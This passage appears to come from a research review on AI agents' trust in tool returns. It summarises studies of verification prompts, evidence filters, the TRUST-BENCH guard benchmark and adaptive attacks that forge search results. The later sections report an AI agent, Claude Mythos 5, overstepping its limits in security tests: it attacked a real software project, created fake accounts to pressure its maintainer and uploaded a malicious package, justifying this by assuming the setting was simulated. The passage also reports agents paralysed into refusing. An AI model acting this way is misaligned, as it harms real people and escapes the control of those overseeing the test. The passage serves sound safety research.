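| Search, adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

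In web search, comparing reduced the adoption of false answers the most, by 7.8 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct. Suppose that adopting a false answer is as bad as losing a right one, and that a share f of results are false. Comparing then beats the original prompt only if 7.8f > 3.3(1 − f), so more than about 30 percent of results must be false. Verifying reduced adoption by 5.4 points without lowering accuracy, so comparing beats it only if the share is above about 58 percent. These figures are averages, and the effects differ between models. Verifying also requires extra tool calls.

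Comparing results did not reduce accuracy with the code executor, probably because a model can redo a calculation. In search, the model has to compare the result with its memory, which may be out of date. About two thirds of the study's search questions were about facts that change.

With verification, search adoption was still 70 percent. The extra searches used the same corrupted tool, so an independent second source might have helped more.

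Yang and colleagues also adjusted doubt by changing three models' internal activations directly rather than using words. For each model, they calculated the average difference between the activations that follow a corrupted code result and those that follow a correct one, then added a multiple of this difference while the model worked on new problems. With a small multiple, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer false results and gave more right answers, and it lost no accuracy when the code executor worked. The other two models adopted fewer false results without a similar gain in right answers. At the largest multiple, all three models lost accuracy when the code results were correct.

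### Rejecting bad evidence without a good alternative

Even a filter that catches every false result may help very little. Zhang, Wan and colleagues, who compared good, misleading and absent evidence, tested a filter that independently fetches two results for each query and passes one on only if the two share at least half of their combined vocabulary. Otherwise, it sends the agent a message that the search found nothing.

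In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the filter never passed on a corrupted result. The next table shows how many F1 points the filter added on HotpotQA, and the effect of a prompt that only warned the agent that its tools might be unreliable.

| Share of results corrupted | Filter, Qwen2.5-7B | Filter, Llama 3.1 8B | Warning, Qwen2.5-7B | Warning, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | −1.7 | +4.9 | +3.2 |
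| 50% | +3.6 | −3.3 | +2.9 | +4.6 |
| 70% | +5.9 | −4.8 | +5.7 | +1.4 |

The difference between the models fits how well each answers with no evidence. Qwen scored 22.3 and Llama only 2.9, so Llama had almost nothing to use in place of a rejected result. The same pattern appeared within Qwen's results. At 70 percent corruption, the filter raised Qwen's success rate by 27.4 points on the 73 questions it could answer when asked directly, and lowered it by 1.3 points on the other 227. Zhang and colleagues call this directional evidence, because it did not consistently meet the statistical threshold they had set in advance.

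The filter's perfect record also covers only one of the two errors, accepting bad results. The filter accepted 51, 23 and 8 percent of results at the three corruption rates. Two independent results would both be clean in 49, 25 and 9 percent of cases, so the filter seems to have accepted a result only when both were clean. If so, at 70 percent corruption it rejected about 70 percent of the good results along with all the bad ones. A weak fallback makes that loss more serious because the agent can't replace the good evidence from memory.

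### Two invented agents

Suppose that a credulous agent and a suspicious one take the same test, and that each answers half of the questions correctly without a tool. With the tool, their results in percent are:

| Agent | Tool return | Right | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Correct | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Credulous | False | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Suspicious | Correct | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Suspicious | False | 40 | 30 | 30 |

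If a share f of returns are false, the credulous agent gets 95 − 85f percent of answers right, and the suspicious one gets 80 − 40f percent. The next table shows these figures for several values of f, along with a net score. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining scores better than being wrong.

| Share of returns that are false | Right, credulous | Right, suspicious | Net score, credulous | Net score, suspicious |
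|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| 10% | 86.5 | 76 | 73 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 78 | 72 | 56 | 62 |
| 40% | 61 | 64 | 22 | 49 |

The suspicious agent gives more right answers than the credulous agent only if more than a third of returns are false, but it has the better net score once more than one return in seven is false. In a test that corrupted every return, it would look four times as accurate as the credulous agent. For a tool that fails one time in ten, however, the credulous agent is the better choice unless a wrong answer does at least 1.75 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

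Running the agents without any evidence shows when each would do better without its tool. Both get half of the questions right unaided, so the credulous agent should give up the tool when more than 53 percent of its returns are false, and the suspicious agent when more than 75 percent are.

These results don't show whether either agent's trust is calibrated. To find out, a tester has to run the same questions at several levels of reliability and give the agent some way to learn which level it faces, such as a few early calls whose results it can check. If the agent then accepts results equally often from a tool that is right 98 percent of the time and from one that is right half the time, it hasn't adjusted its trust, even if its average score is good.

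### Safe cases that look like dangerous ones

The correct returns in a test should resemble the false ones; otherwise an agent can do well by recognising a style. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built matched pairs of malicious and safe episodes for TRUST-BENCH. In each of the benchmark's 1,970 episodes, an agent makes three trial calls to a tool and then proposes a final call, which a guard program must allow or reject. The malicious tools behave much like normal ones until the final call meets a hidden condition. For example, one search tool does harm only if the call exports data with cross-checking and citations switched off. In the matching safe episode, the task and the tool look the same, but the final call leaves both settings on and exports nothing.

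If A is the percentage of malicious calls that the guard allows and R the percentage of safe calls that it rejects, its score is

100 − 2A − 1.5R

with a minimum of zero. A guard that allows everything scores zero, and so does one that rejects everything. GPT-5.4, used as a guard without special training, also scored zero. It allowed 22.2 percent of malicious calls, which might seem tolerable, but it rejected 80.4 percent of safe ones.

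Two guards based on Llama 3.1 8B show why the safe episodes matter. One learned from both the trial calls and the final call, and the other from the final call alone. They blocked 95.4 and 95.5 percent of malicious calls, so malicious episodes alone couldn't have distinguished them. But the first rejected 18.8 percent of safe calls and the second 89.0 percent.

The safe episodes were just as important for testing Yan and colleagues' trained guard on tools it hadn't seen in training. On familiar kinds of tool, the best version of the guard allowed 4.2 percent of malicious calls and rejected 5.0 percent of safe ones. On unfamiliar kinds, it allowed only 2.4 percent of malicious calls but rejected 25.5 percent of safe ones, and its score fell from 84.2 to 56.9. The unfamiliar episodes came from other benchmarks and were simpler, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

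Those rejections matter more when attacks are rare. If one call in a thousand is malicious, even the guard with error rates of 4.2 and 5.0 percent rejects about 52 safe calls for every attack it stops. TRUST-BENCH's score doesn't account for how common attacks are, so a developer would need to recalculate it for the tools an agent uses.

The benchmark has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Its episodes are constructed, the number of trial calls is always three, and the guard can't investigate further or ask the user. In one of the paper's examples, the guard had reason for suspicion because two of the three trial calls reported mismatched checksums, but a more careful attacker would try to avoid leaving such evidence.

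### Attackers who adapt

An agent that resists a fixed set of attacks may not resist an attacker that learns from its failures. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking program a pool of up to ten written strategies for forging search results. After each round, a language model compared successful and failed attempts and wrote improved strategies. From the second round on, the search agent's prompt described the previous round's strategies. One early strategy produced vague contradictions about history, and its successor produced several linked fakes that all supported the same false fact.

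Wang and colleagues counted an agent as paralysed when it noticed a conflict between forged and real documents, couldn't resolve it and refused to answer. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 HotpotQA questions, in percent, were:

| Attack | Right and not influenced | Adopted a forgery | Paralysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | – | – |
| AuthChain, a fixed method | 37 | 55 | 8 |
| Adaptive, round 1 | 11 | 24 | 65 |
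| Adaptive, round 3 | 9 | 6 | 81 |

The agent gave far fewer sound answers in the third round than against AuthChain, even though it adopted about one-ninth as many forgeries. Counting only adopted forgeries would therefore be misleading. The warnings in the agent's prompt didn't cause most of the paralysis, because it was already paralysed on 65 percent of questions in the first round, before it had received any warnings.

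A refusal is usually less harmful than a false answer, and it can be the right response when sources conflict. But an attacker who wants to keep people from learning something succeeds either way. The attacking program in this study counted adoption and paralysis as equal successes, so nothing steered it toward lies that agents would believe. An attacker who wanted a particular false answer might have caused more adoption and less paralysis.

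Warnings helped some agents much more than others. GLM-5.1 gave sound answers to 30 percent of the HotpotQA questions in the first round, without warnings, and to 79 percent in the third. Across all five models and three sets of questions, AuthChain caused adoption or paralysis in 55.7 percent of cases, and in 37.5 percent when the agents had a description of the current attack. With such a description, the adaptive attacks still succeeded in 60.5 to 64.9 percent of cases. The main results don't include agents that read the warnings but faced no attack, so they don't show how often the warnings would lead an agent to refuse ordinary questions.

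### Doubting whether the setting is real

An agent can also misjudge its whole setting. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, calling the people involved "personas".

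*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed this run from just before the model submitted the code. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. Some suggested, and others stated outright, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A program without internet access simulated the tool returns. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer more often than not that attacking would do harm and was out of scope.

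An explicit order was much more effective than evidence at preventing attacks. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That rate is still high for such a clear instruction, though developers would normally put one in the prompt, not in a summary.

The model's reasoning was also one-sided. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent. A person who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so finding it should not change the odds. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

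Even a well-founded belief that it was in a simulation wouldn't have justified the agent's attack, because attacking a real target by mistake is much worse than failing an exercise by holding back. Suppose a real attack does 100 times as much harm as completing the exercise does good. The agent should then attack only if the probability that the target is real is below 1/101, or about 1 percent, so it should hold back even if it is 95 percent sure that it is in a simulation.

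*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes similar behaviour in separate incidents, in which a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated hacking exercises to the internet. In one run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the tool returns gave considerable evidence that it did. Here, the agent needed to trust its tools more and its instructions less. When Anthropic showed the tool returns one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence better than it did while pursuing the task.

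Better beliefs might not have been enough, however. Mythos 5 sometimes responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. In replays, stronger evidence made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. To test such a model for both too little and too much doubt, one could pair authorised exercises with nearly identical unauthorised ones, and count attacks in the unauthorised exercises and refusals in the authorised ones.

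Replays are a flawed test of this kind of doubt, because a model that says it is in a simulation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be evaluating its alignment, so its restraint may not carry over to ordinary use. AISI recommends treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model says the setting is simulated.

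Training in simulated environments may teach agents to discount signs of the real world. Under the checking model, an agent trained only in simulations loses no reward by assuming that it is in one, just as it loses none by trusting a tool that never fails.

Anthropic searched its models and training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no definitive cause. Some reinforcement learning runs contained such reasoning, but it didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced it on a separate test, and the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates.

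This evidence is thin because it comes from one company's review of its own models, and biased reasoning includes more than discounting signs that a setting is real. A steady rate of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning suggests that the rewards didn't strengthen the habit, but the model could have acquired it earlier and kept it. A poor argument that the setting is simulated is also hard to notice during training when the setting really is simulated, because the conclusion is correct.
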